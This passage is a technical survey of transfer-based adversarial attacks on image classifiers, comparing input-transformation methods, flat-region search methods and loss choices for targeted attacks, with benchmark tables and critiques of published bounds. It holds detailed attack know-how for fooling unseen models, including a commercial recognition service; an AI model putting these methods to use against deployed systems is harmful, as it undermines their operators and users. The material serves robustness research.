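The scale-invariant attack (SIM) multiplies all pixel values by factors such as one half or one quarter, which fades the image towards a plain colour without changing its dimensions. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) extends this to fades, or paths, towards 27 different colours. According to the paper, using more paths should improve transfer but requires more computation, so its method selects the most useful ones.

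Admix adds a faint image from another class while keeping the original label. SSM, also called SSA, randomly alters the image's frequency components.

Other attacks transform parts of the image separately. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) changes the scale of blocks instead. The transformed copies can look unnatural, but they keep much of the local detail.

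Learned transformations (L2T), from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), start from a pool of operations, each with a probability. At every step the attack samples several combinations, updates the image, and then adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent. (For targeted attacks, *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) kept only shears, shifts, rotations and flips.)

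*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPS, which adds random noise to the image and then applies random chains of operations, including those of DIM and SIM. OPS averages the gradients over all the combinations.

These benchmark results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The copy counts for SIM and SSM are the usual settings, as listed in *Adversarial Example Soups* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

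| Attack | Gradients per step | Average, all 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| TIM (blurred gradient) | 1 | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| SIM (scaled copies) | 5 | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| DIM (resize and pad) | 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| Admix | several | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| SSM (altered frequencies) | 20 | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| BSR (shuffled, rotated blocks) | several | 74.0% | 71.9% |
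| L2T (learned transformations) | several | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| OPS | adjustable, up to hundreds | 91.2% | 90.4% |

### How much of the gain is just computation?

The number of gradients doesn't explain the ranking by itself. DIM beats SIM with a fifth of the gradients. SSM and VMI-FGSM both usually compute about 20 per step, but SSM averages 66.3% on unseen models and VMI-FGSM 48.8%. VMI-FGSM only adds noise to its copies of the image, so the kind of variation seems to matter. PGN also achieves a large gain without image transformations. It samples noisy copies and searches for flat regions of the loss, and it averages 68.2%.

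Using more copies with the same type of transformation can also help a lot. The DEM attack averages over several copies resized by different factors. Its success rate on unseen models is 65.5%, 20 points higher than that of DIM, which uses a single copy. Part of this gain may come from the choice of resizing factors.

Yang and colleagues ran each attack ten times and averaged the ten finished images, which takes ten times the computation. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, this raised average success on ten targets from 17.5% to 19.9% for MI-FGSM and from 23.1% to 32.9% for DIM. MI-FGSM has no random element except small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, while DIM draws new transformations in each run. Averaging also raised SIM's success from 36.6% to 43.4%, even though SIM makes the same scaled copies every time, so the extra computation can help without new transformations in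 each run.

OPS is the hardest case to judge because its cost is adjustable. With N_e noise samples and N_p chains of operations, T steps require

$$T \times (N_p N_e + 1)$$

gradients. For ten steps, that is 1,010 gradients if both numbers are 10, and 9,010 if both are 30. MI-FGSM needs 10, and an attack with 20 copies per step needs 200. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their code for each attack's settings, and their table gives no costs next to the success rates. The 91.2% may therefore reflect far more computation than the 74.0% for BSR.

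Guo and colleagues plotted success against running time for attacks from a ResNet-18 on the transformer ViT, and report that OPS beats its rivals on both. The five OPS results labelled in their plot appear to come from the five settings that use the most computation. If so, success rose only from 71.2% to 76.3% while the number of gradients grew ninefold. Gradients beyond the first thousand therefore seem to add little. Running BSR and L2T with the same number of gradients as OPS would show how much OPS's mixture of transformations contributes.

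### What do the transformations change?

Guo and colleagues argue that transformations simulate other models. A network with a resizing step in front of it is a different classifier, so averaging over transformations resembles attacking many models at once. To show that real targets lie near the surrogate, they define the distance between two classifiers as the difference in their *average* loss. This is a weak notion of closeness, because two networks with equal average loss have distance zero even if they fail on different images and have unrelated gradients. So they haven't shown that a transformed surrogate behaves more like the target.

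Another explanation, which is easier to measure, is that transformations reduce noise. If a surrogate's gradient is noisy, averaging over transformed copies of the image may cancel the noise and leave the part that other models share. Jiang and Chen (2026) tested this on 15 ImageNet surrogates in *The Scissors Effect*, comparing the variance of an average over 20 resized and padded copies with that of a single ordinary gradient. The average had lower variance for all six normally trained surrogates. For ResNet-50, it was 0.057 times the variance of the single gradient. But the average was noisier for eight of the nine adversarially trained surrogates, because their gradients had little noise to begin with and the random transformations added some.

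These measurements explain attacks that average many copies better than they explain DIM, which uses one. Averaging 20 independent gradients cuts the variance to a twentieth, so the figure for ResNet-50 implies a ratio of about 1.1 for a single transformed copy, whose gradient is therefore no less noisy than an ordinary one. Momentum may do the averaging in DIM, since fresh transformations should make the errors at successive steps less alike.

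Jiang and Chen also separated resizing from shifting. These are the average success rates against three targets:

| Transformation | Two ordinary surrogates | Four adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Resizing only | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Shifting only | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Both | 60.2% | 61.5% |

On ordinary surrogates, shifting the image helped more than resizing it, even though resizing smooths the image slightly and shifting preserves its detail. This is evidence against the idea that DIM works mainly by removing high frequencies. Frequencies may still matter indirectly, because fine detail in the gradient is probably the most likely to cancel when the attack accumulates gradients from different positions.

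Smoothing seems to better explain the *harm* to adversarially trained surrogates. Their gradients already contain less fine detail, and resizing caused most of the harm. When Jiang and Chen switched to bicubic interpolation, which smooths less, the harm roughly halved.

Transformations might also spread the perturbation over more of the object, so that it affects models that rely on different parts. The strong results of BSR and other block-based attacks fit both this idea and the noise explanation, since rearranging blocks also produces very varied gradients. The attention maps that Dong and colleagues show are only examples. A controlled test would spread the perturbation more widely while keeping the number and variety of the gradients the same.

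Xie and colleagues suggested another reason, which they did not test. Networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries, and a perturbation that still fools a network after small transformations would then lie in a wider region of error, which is more likely to overlap with another network's.

### When transformations hurt

Resizing and padding can make transfer worse when the surrogate is adversarially trained. In Jiang and Chen's main test, transforming the image at every step raised the average success rate on four ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained. The adversarially trained surrogate still did better, but its lead shrank from 32.0 to 7.1 percentage points.

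A low level of adversarial training reversed the effect. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin using ResNet-50 surrogates trained against perturbations of different sizes. Input diversity added 13.0 points for the ordinary surrogate, but subtracted 5.5 points for one trained at only 0.5/255 and 12.5 points for one trained at 2/255. The change was more gradual against ViT.

The surrogate trained at 8/255 is a problem for the noise explanation. Its gradients were as noisy as those of an ordinary network, and averaging reduced the noise just as well, yet input diversity still lowered transfer by 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that their account doesn't cover this case.

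The size of the harm also depends on how researchers run the attack. With the adversarially trained surrogate, input diversity reduced success on Swin from 68.6% to 55.5% in one software library, but only from 42.2% to 40.5% in another with different default steps and preprocessing.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, an ordinary surrogate gained 3.9 points at p = 0.4 but only 0.5 at p = 1, so too much transformation can remove most of the benefit even without adversarial training. The harm to adversarially trained surrogates nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the target was also adversarially trained. On CIFAR-100, the effects were within 1.5 points of zero.

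Jiang and Chen propose using the surrogate alone to predict whether random transformations will help or hurt transfer. They measure the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient at an image and its gradients at slightly noisy copies, and predict harm when the value is above 0.92. The rule was right for seven ImageNet surrogates that they had not used to set the threshold, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100. They found no advantage over knowing whether the surrogate was adversarially trained.

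## Do perturbations in flat regions of the loss transfer better?

A perturbation that still works after small changes to the image must lie in a region where the surrogate's loss stays high. Many researchers think transferable perturbations are found in such flat regions, and several of the strongest attacks search for these regions directly.

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks. It is 1 − 100x² near the first and 0.9 − x² near the second, where x is the distance from the top of that peak. An attack that only maximises the loss will end at the top of the first peak, because it is higher. Now suppose the target's loss has the same two peaks, each shifted by 0.1. The target's loss at the point the attack found is 1 − 100 × 0.1² = 0. At the top of the surrogate's second, flatter peak, it would have been 0.9 − 0.1² = 0.89.

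The attacker can find the flat peak by maximising the *average* loss within some distance r of a point. The average is 1 − 100r²/3 for the sharp peak and 0.9 − r²/3 for the flat one, so the flat peak has the higher average when r is above about 0.055. Maximising the *lowest* loss within that distance also finds the flat peak when r is above about 0.032.

The example assumes the two losses differ only by a small shift. If the target's loss has no peak nearby, a flat peak in the surrogate's loss does not help the perturbation transfer.

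The idea comes from research on training, where flatness usually refers to a model's weights rather than its input. A network is in a flat region if its training loss stays low when its weights change a little, and training methods that look for such regions often improve accuracy on new data. Applied to attacks, the analogy treats the perturbation as the weights and the models as the data. Its foundation is weak because the link between flatness and accuracy is disputed. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found no strong correlation between the two, particularly in large networks.

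An attacker can change the surrogate instead of the perturbation. *Going Further* (2023) connects flatness with stopping the surrogate's training early, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* connects it with the surrogate's smoothness. The attacks below don't change the surrogate.

### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

An early attack of this kind came from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that two accurate models have similar losses on a large scale, but that each loss also has small ripples of its own. The ripples make the surrogate's gradient noisy. Their variance-reduced attack therefore maximises a smoothed loss, the average over copies of the image with random noise ξ, and estimates its gradient from m copies:

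$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(x+\xi)\right], \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x+\xi_i)$$

For both pairs of networks they checked, the cosine between G and the target's gradient rose steadily with m. They also split a ResNet-34 gradient into a component along the averaged direction and a perpendicular remainder. On their example image, a small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small move along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not.

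Wu and colleagues then compared attacks that each used 100 gradients per image. I-FGSM took 100 steps with one gradient each, and the variance-reduced attack took five steps with 20 each. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the success rate on ResNet-152 was 50.1% for I-FGSM and 80.6% for the variance-reduced attack. The smaller number of steps probably doesn't explain the difference. With the same surrogate, I-FGSM's success rate on VGG-13 was 58.7% with five steps and 62.2% with 100, while the variance-reduced attack's was 82.2%.

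The gain also appears in one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 copies raised FGSM's success rate from 71.6% to 90.0% with a ResNet-20 surrogate and a DenseNet target. FGSM's perturbations are about equally large with or without averaging, and a single step leaves little room to search for a flat peak, so most of this gain must come from a better direction.

### Attacks that search for flat regions

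Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss near the perturbed image:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(f(x^{adv}+n), y)$$

At each step, RAP first moves *downhill* from the current image to a nearby point where the surrogate's loss is low, then uses the gradient there to update the current image. This takes a lot of computation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran RAP for 400 steps, with a ten-step downhill search at each step after the first 100. This required about 3,400 gradients per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

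The gradient norm penalty (GNP) subtracts λ‖g(x)‖ from the loss, where g is the surrogate's gradient. This discourages steep points, but it doesn't penalize the top of a sharp peak inside the budget, because the gradient there is zero.

Maximising the penalised loss requires the gradient of ‖g(x)‖, which depends on the second derivatives of the loss. These are too expensive to compute in full, so the attack estimates the change in g by comparing two nearby points. If u is the direction of g and k is a small distance, then

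$$\nabla\left(L - \lambda\lVert g\rVert\right) \approx \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{k}\right) g(x) + \frac{\lambda}{k}\, g(x-ku)$$

For λ between 0 and k, this is a weighted average of two gradients, one at the image and one at a point slightly downhill from it. At λ = k, only the downhill gradient remains, which is close to RAP with a single downhill step.

PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises the gradient norm at random points around the image. This fixes GNP's weakness, because the steep sides of a sharp peak have large gradients that PGN penalises. Qiu and colleagues sampled 20 points per step, up to 48/255 from the current image. That is three times the perturbation budget, so the region is not very local.

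Maximin expected flatness (MEF) is a later version of Qiu and colleagues' own attack, NCS. NCS samples points around the image, moves each one slightly towards lower values of its objective, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[J] - \lambda\,\sigma(J)$$

where σ(J) is the standard deviation of the loss over the sampled points. It reuses gradients from earlier steps to guess which way to move the points, so this part needs no extra gradients. Qiu and colleagues prove that NCS becomes RAP if it uses one point and the two search regions have the same size. It becomes PGN if the points stay where they are and the region is small, because the loss then varies in proportion to the gradient norm.

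The following results come from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, at its usual perturbation budget of 16/255. IE-FGSM and GRA are not designed to find flat regions and are included for comparison.

| Attack | Where it computes gradients | Average, all 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | At the image | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| IE-FGSM | At the image and a point uphill | 43.1% | 38.3% |
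| GNP | At the image and a second point along the gradient | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| RAP | At a nearby point with low loss | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| GRA | At the image and random neighbours | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| PGN | At random neighbours, with a gradient penalty | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | At random neighbours, moved towards low loss | 77.5% | 75.7% |

MEF has the highest average of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, and PGN the second highest.

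The advantage is much less consistent in tests by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, 2025), who attacked five surrogates at once and tried the images on 31 other models. TPA is an attack by Fan and colleagues that also penalises gradients at neighbouring points.

| Attack | Untargeted, budget 4/255 | Targeted, budget 16/255 |
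|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 30.1% | 1.9% |
| RAP | 25.4% | 5.4% |
| TPA | 28.2% | 0.5% |
| MEF | 30.1% | 18.1% |
| PGN | 34.5% | 15.1% |

At the small budget, only PGN beat MI-FGSM. The settings may have disadvantaged some attacks, since MEF ran for 200 steps here and its earlier version normally takes 10. But the large gains in the 2026 benchmark don't carry over to every budget and set of surrogates.

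### What can theory guarantee?

One limitation the PGN paper lists is the lack of a theory linking flatness to transfer. Later papers have proved bounds, but each bound contains a term for the difference between the source and target models, which the attacker can't measure or control through flatness.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) has the simplest version, which bounds the target's average loss around the perturbed image by the sum of the surrogate's loss, a flatness term, and the largest difference between the two models' losses in that region. Low loss means a successful attack here. The last term makes the bound almost true by definition, and nothing limits how large that term can be.

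Fan and colleagues bound the gap D, the target's loss minus the surrogate's. With F for the surrogate's probability of the correct label, δ for the perturbation and C for a constant no larger than 1, their bound is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[D(x+\delta)^2] \le{}& \mathbb{E}\left[D(x)^2 + C\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\right] \\ &+ (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla \log F(x+\delta)\rVert^2\right] \\ &+ 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\left|\partial_i^2 \log F(x+\delta)\right|\Big]\end{aligned}$$

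The first line measures how much the models differ on the clean image, the second the steepness of the surrogate's loss at the perturbed image, and the third its curvature there. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The probability density of natural images is bounded.
- The gradient of that density is also bounded.
- A perturbed image is no more likely to occur in nature than the original.
- The surrogate's loss on the perturbed image is at least as high as the target's.
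- The surrogate is a ResNet-like network with ReLU units.

The bound also requires ‖δ‖² to be small, which it isn't in most transfer attacks. A perturbation with an RMSE of 12/255 on an image with 150,528 values has a ‖δ‖² of about 333, which multiplies all the gradient terms. Fan and colleagues expect the first line of the bound to be modest because similar models should have similar gradients. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost perpendicular, in which case ∇D is larger than either gradient alone.

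Fan and colleagues derive a minimum for the target's loss from this bound, but the minimum doesn't follow. They state that the target's squared loss is at least |L² − K|, where L is the surrogate's loss and K is the right-hand side above. Suppose the losses are 5 on the surrogate and 1 on the target, so that D² = 16, and K is also 16. The formula then gives a minimum of 9, but the target's squared loss is 1. In such a case, the bound implies only that the target's loss is at least L − √K.

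Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness does not guarantee transfer, but by flatness they mean only a small gradient at the perturbed image. By that measure, the peak of 1 − 100x² is perfectly flat, though most people would call it sharp because of its curvature, which the third line of the bound penalises. The result therefore challenges the hypothesis less than it seems to, and is better read as a reason to measure flatness over a whole neighbourhood. Their own attack, TPA, does this in much the same way as PGN, which they leave out of their main tests.

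Zheng and colleagues treat the surrogates as K random draws from one distribution of models and the target as a draw from another. They define risk as the attack's expected failure, so lower is better for the attacker. With high probability, the risk on the target distribution is at most

$$\text{surrogate risk} + \text{sharpness} + \frac{1}{c_1}D_\phi + c_2 r + \varepsilon_{PAC}$$

Sharpness is the largest increase in surrogate risk within a distance ρ of the perturbed image. D_φ measures how differently the two distributions of models respond to perturbations that work on the surrogates. r is an upper limit on the surrogate risk, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that must satisfy a condition. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can't compute D_φ without knowing the target distribution, which the attacker doesn't know.

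The last term, ε_PAC, accounts for having only K surrogates. It has K − 1 in the denominator, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an attack with one surrogate, the usual case in this field. Even with 200 surrogates, the term is about 11 for 150,528 input values and a ρ equal to the size limit on the perturbation, which makes the bound useless if the loss runs from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues also took their 200 surrogates from only five training runs, saving 40 copies from each, so the surrogates are not independent draws.

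Smoothness can even help a defender. *TRS* proves a limit on transfer between models with poorly aligned gradients, and the limit holds for larger perturbations when the models' losses are smoother. But that result is about the smoothness of the models being attacked, while a flat-region attack looks for a flat point on a surrogate whose loss may be quite rough elsewhere.

### Flatness or sampling?

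PGN and MEF compute gradients at many neighbouring points, so they may work mainly because averaging removes noise. This explanation overlaps with the flatness one, since maximising an average loss also favours flat peaks. But averaging can help even where there is no flat peak. Suppose the surrogate's loss is a steady slope with small ripples, and the target's loss has the same slope with different ripples. I-FGSM may get stuck on a ripple. An attack that averages over the ripples climbs to the edge of the perturbation budget and transfers well, even though it ends on a slope.

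The benchmark gives some support to the sampling explanation. GRA has no flatness penalty, yet it comes within 3 points of PGN on unseen models. It averages the gradients of random neighbours and takes smaller steps where the gradient's sign keeps changing. VMI-FGSM also averages over neighbours but scores only 48.8%, so the details of the sampling seem to matter more than the penalty.

The comparison between GNP and IE-FGSM is even harder to reconcile with the flatness explanation. GNP penalises steepness, while IE-FGSM averages the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point slightly uphill, which by the approximation above slightly rewards steepness. Yet the two attacks score almost the same on unseen models, at 38.9% and 38.3% respectively.

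The explicit flatness term in NCS may also contribute little to its performance. Qiu and colleagues set λ, the weight on the standard deviation, to the step size divided by the number of steps. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about 0.0006, so the standard deviation hardly affects the objective. The objective is then mostly an average over neighbours that the attack has moved towards lower loss.

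RAP is better evidence for flatness because it doesn't average gradients within a step. It uses the downhill search only to choose where to compute the next gradient. Zheng and colleagues tested the search by removing it from their attack, DRAP, which applies RAP to each surrogate in turn. Average success fell from 46.1% to 43.6%, and success on ordinary transformers fell from 42.6% to 36.3%. When they combined DRAP with input diversity, removing the search lowered success by only 1.1 points. Flatness therefore seems to have an effect of its own, but a small one in these tests. Even this may be an overestimate, because the full attack also computed five extra gradients at most steps.

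A controlled comparison would run PGN with and without its penalty, using the same sampled points, number of gradients and final L2 size. For RAP, the control would replace the nearby point of lowest loss with a random point at the same distance, and use the saved gradient computations for extra steps or averaging. Researchers could also compare finished perturbations that have the same size and surrogate loss but differ in flatness. If the flatter ones still transferred better, neither size nor success on the surrogate could explain the difference.

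## Which loss should the attack optimise?

Most of the attacks described so far use the cross-entropy loss. Other losses computed from the logits often improve untargeted attacks only slightly, but they can more than double the success rate of targeted ones.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, used four surrogates to perturb 100 images, aimed each at a chosen wrong label, and tested them on Google's image-recognition service. They compared cross-entropy with a loss that simply raises the chosen class's logit. The service stopped returning the correct label for 51 images with each loss, but it returned the chosen label for only 7 images with cross-entropy and 18 with the logit loss.

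Rescaling cross-entropy also gives mixed results in untargeted attacks. In *Fuzziness-tuned*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) rescale the logits and probabilities inside the loss and report gains of up to 12.69% on CIFAR-10 but at most 4.14% on ordinary ImageNet networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the *Fuzziness-tuned* loss averages 32.1% on the 12 unseen models, slightly below the 33.1% of MI-FGSM with ordinary cross-entropy.

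### Why targeted transfer is harder

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out that an untargeted attack is in effect a targeted attack on whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. To see how much the choice of class matters, Zhao and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by the score a model gave them on the clean image, then aimed at classes further and further down the list.

| Rank of the chosen class | Success with cross-entropy | Success with the logit loss |
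|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy did better than the logit loss when the target was the second most likely class, where a targeted attack is almost the same as an untargeted one. The logit loss overtook it as the target class became less likely.

Zhao and colleagues also let perturbations grow without a size limit, starting from random noise. The resulting perturbations showed recognisable traits of the chosen class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that different models and people both recognise, while an untargeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

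### The shrinking gradient

The cross-entropy gradient explains part of the difference. Write z_t for the logit of the chosen class and p_t for its probability. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to the chosen class's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -(1-p_t)$$

The gradient therefore shrinks as the attack succeeds on the surrogate:

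| Probability of the chosen class | Size of the cross-entropy gradient | Size of the logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

The logit loss is L = −z_t, so its derivative with respect to z_t is always −1. The attack therefore keeps raising the target logit even after the surrogate gives the target class a probability close to 1.

In an untargeted attack the cross-entropy gradient changes the other way. Its size is 1 minus the probability of the *correct* class, which is small at the start and approaches 1 as the attack succeeds. The gradient is therefore strongest when the attacker wants to push the image well past the surrogate's decision boundary.

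### The Poincaré and triplet losses

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, tried to make the gradient grow instead. They use the Poincaré distance, a measure on the inside of a ball in which distances become enormous near the edge:

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Here u is the logit vector, rescaled to fit inside the ball, and v is a point almost on the edge that represents the target class. The gradient gets larger as u approaches v.

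They add a triplet loss to move the image away from the correct class, because a perturbed image can approach the chosen class on the surrogate and still look like the original to the target model. With D for the angular distance between the logits and a class, y_t for the chosen class and y_o for the correct one, it is

$$L_{trip} = \left[D(l, y_t) - D(l, y_o) + \gamma\right]_+$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Since D(l, y) is 1 − |z_y|/‖l‖, the loss simplifies to

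$$L_{trip} = \left[\frac{|z_o| - |z_t|}{\lVert l\rVert} + \gamma\right]_+$$

Li, Deng and colleagues set γ to 0.007, so the triplet loss falls to zero once the chosen class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector. This probably happens early in most attacks.

In their tests, each attack used five surrogates, input diversity and 20 steps, and they tried the resulting images on a sixth network. Average success was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with the triplet loss added. Most of the gain came from the Poincaré distance.

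### Running the attack for longer

Zhao and colleagues argue that results like these compare attacks that have not finished. Untargeted attacks level off quickly, and researchers had given targeted attacks similarly few steps, typically 20 or fewer. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs for 300 steps of size 2, with a budget of 16, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. All the attacks combined momentum, input diversity and a blurred gradient. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

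| Target model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Poincaré and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Poincaré and triplet | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

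After 20 steps, the three losses were within 3 points of one another on DenseNet-121. After 300 steps, the logit loss led cross-entropy by 30 points.

Stopping an attack early could reverse the ranking of losses. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once and tested on a network of similar design, the Poincaré and triplet losses beat cross-entropy after 20 steps, 56.8% to 51.6%. After 100 steps, they trailed it, 84.4% to 87.7%. The logit loss reached 88.1%, so its advantage over cross-entropy nearly disappeared in this easier test.

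Attacks using the logit loss still transferred poorly between some pairs of networks. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, they succeeded on only 9.4% of images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, they succeeded on at most 13.2% for any target network, compared with at most 0.6% for cross-entropy.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit loss with TTP, which trains a separate image generator for each chosen class on many extra images. With one surrogate and a budget of 16, TTP scored 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and the logit loss 75.9%. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit loss led by 99.4% to 92.9% at the same budget, and by 92.6% to 63.2% at a budget of 8. The logit loss has a one-line formula and takes much less compute, yet it was roughly as good as TTP with one surrogate and better with four.

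### If only the sign counts, why does size matter?

The gradient argument has a gap, because a tiny gradient should be as useful as a large one to both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by 0.001 changes nothing. MI-FGSM also divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum.

Li, Deng and colleagues see the division as part of the problem because it gives every gradient the same weight in the momentum, however little information it contains. They report that successive updates then become very similar, which they call "noise curing". But momentum with a decay factor of 1 makes successive updates similar under almost any loss. Their own algorithm also leaves out the division, which gives more weight to later steps, where the Poincaré gradients are larger. Their comparison therefore changes both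 the loss and the weighting of the steps.

Without the division, gradient size matters. Suppose the first three gradients of a 300-step attack each have size 1 and the other 297 each have size 0.01. With a decay factor of 1, the later gradients add up to at most 2.97, while the first three can add up to 3, so most of the steps would hardly affect the attack's direction.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Poincaré loss does badly against varied surrogates because its growing gradients make the steps too large. However, in the formulas they give, every step has the same size whatever the gradient, so their suggestion does not explain the poor performance.

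A better answer is that the losses also differ in *direction*. Cross-entropy's gradient can be split into a size and a direction:

$$-\nabla L = (1-p_t)\left(\nabla z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \nabla z_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}$$

The weights q_i add up to 1 and are largest for the strongest rival classes. Taking the sign removes the factor 1 − p_t but leaves the bracketed term. The logit loss therefore only raises the chosen logit, while cross-entropy also pushes down its closest rivals on the surrogate, which may well differ from the closest rivals on another model.

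### Temperature and margin

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, looked at the margin between the chosen logit and the others. In attacks on ResNet-50 that used cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly and then stopped growing, after which the chosen logit and the other logits fell together. With the logit loss, the margin kept increasing.

They therefore divided all the logits by a constant temperature T before computing cross-entropy. With two classes and a margin of 10, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.00005. Setting T = 5 reduces the margin to 2, which raises 1 − p_t to 0.12.

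Temperature also changes the direction of the gradient. As T rises, the weights q_i spread out until every rival counts almost equally. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient then points almost the same way as the logit loss's gradient but is only 1/T as large, and they note that sign steps ignore this difference in size. Their success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps fit this:

| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
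|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (the usual form) | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 13.9% |

A moderate temperature beat the logit loss by 6 points on ResNet-50 but did not beat it on VGG-16. Spreading some of the attack's pressure over many competing classes therefore seems to help on ResNet-50.

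The best temperature depends on the surrogate, so Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. This keeps the rescaled gap at 1, so the probability of the chosen class can never exceed 0.73. The method needs no tuning, and its success rate was 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG-16. But when they varied the rank of the chosen class, its success rate from ResNet-50 fell to 23.0% for the lowest-ranked class, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss. It was also only 51.6% for the class ranked 500th, which is hard to reconcile with the 76.5% in the main test.

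A third version minimises the angle between the image's features and the weights of the chosen class. It worked well with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (77.2%) but failed with VGG-16 (0.5%). Combining it with T = 5 gave 82.4% from ResNet-50, the highest result for that pair. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), normalises the logits to try to avoid having to choose a version for each surrogate, and reports better results than the logit loss.

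The Carlini–Wagner loss helps to separate size from direction. It compares the chosen class with its single strongest rival:

$$L_{CW} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The confidence margin κ sets how far the chosen logit must exceed the largest other logit before the attack may stop. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the surrogate's decision boundary. Until the gap reaches κ, the gradient with respect to the chosen logit has a constant magnitude of 1.

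Zhao and colleagues found that this loss did consistently worse than the logit loss, even with a large κ. This suggests that shrinking gradients aren't the whole problem, because if they were, a large κ should make the two losses perform about equally. Early in the attack, this loss also did worse than cross-entropy. Raising κ helped up to a point and then reduced success. Leaving κ out, which presumably removes the stopping rule, worked about as well as setting it to a good value. They suggest that lowering the strongest rival's logit interferes with raising the chosen one.

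So the direction of the gradient matters, and concentrating on a single rival seems to be a poor choice. It is less clear how much the shrinking of gradients matters, because temperature changes both their size and their direction. An experiment could settle this by rescaling every gradient to the same length before adding it to the momentum, then comparing the losses.

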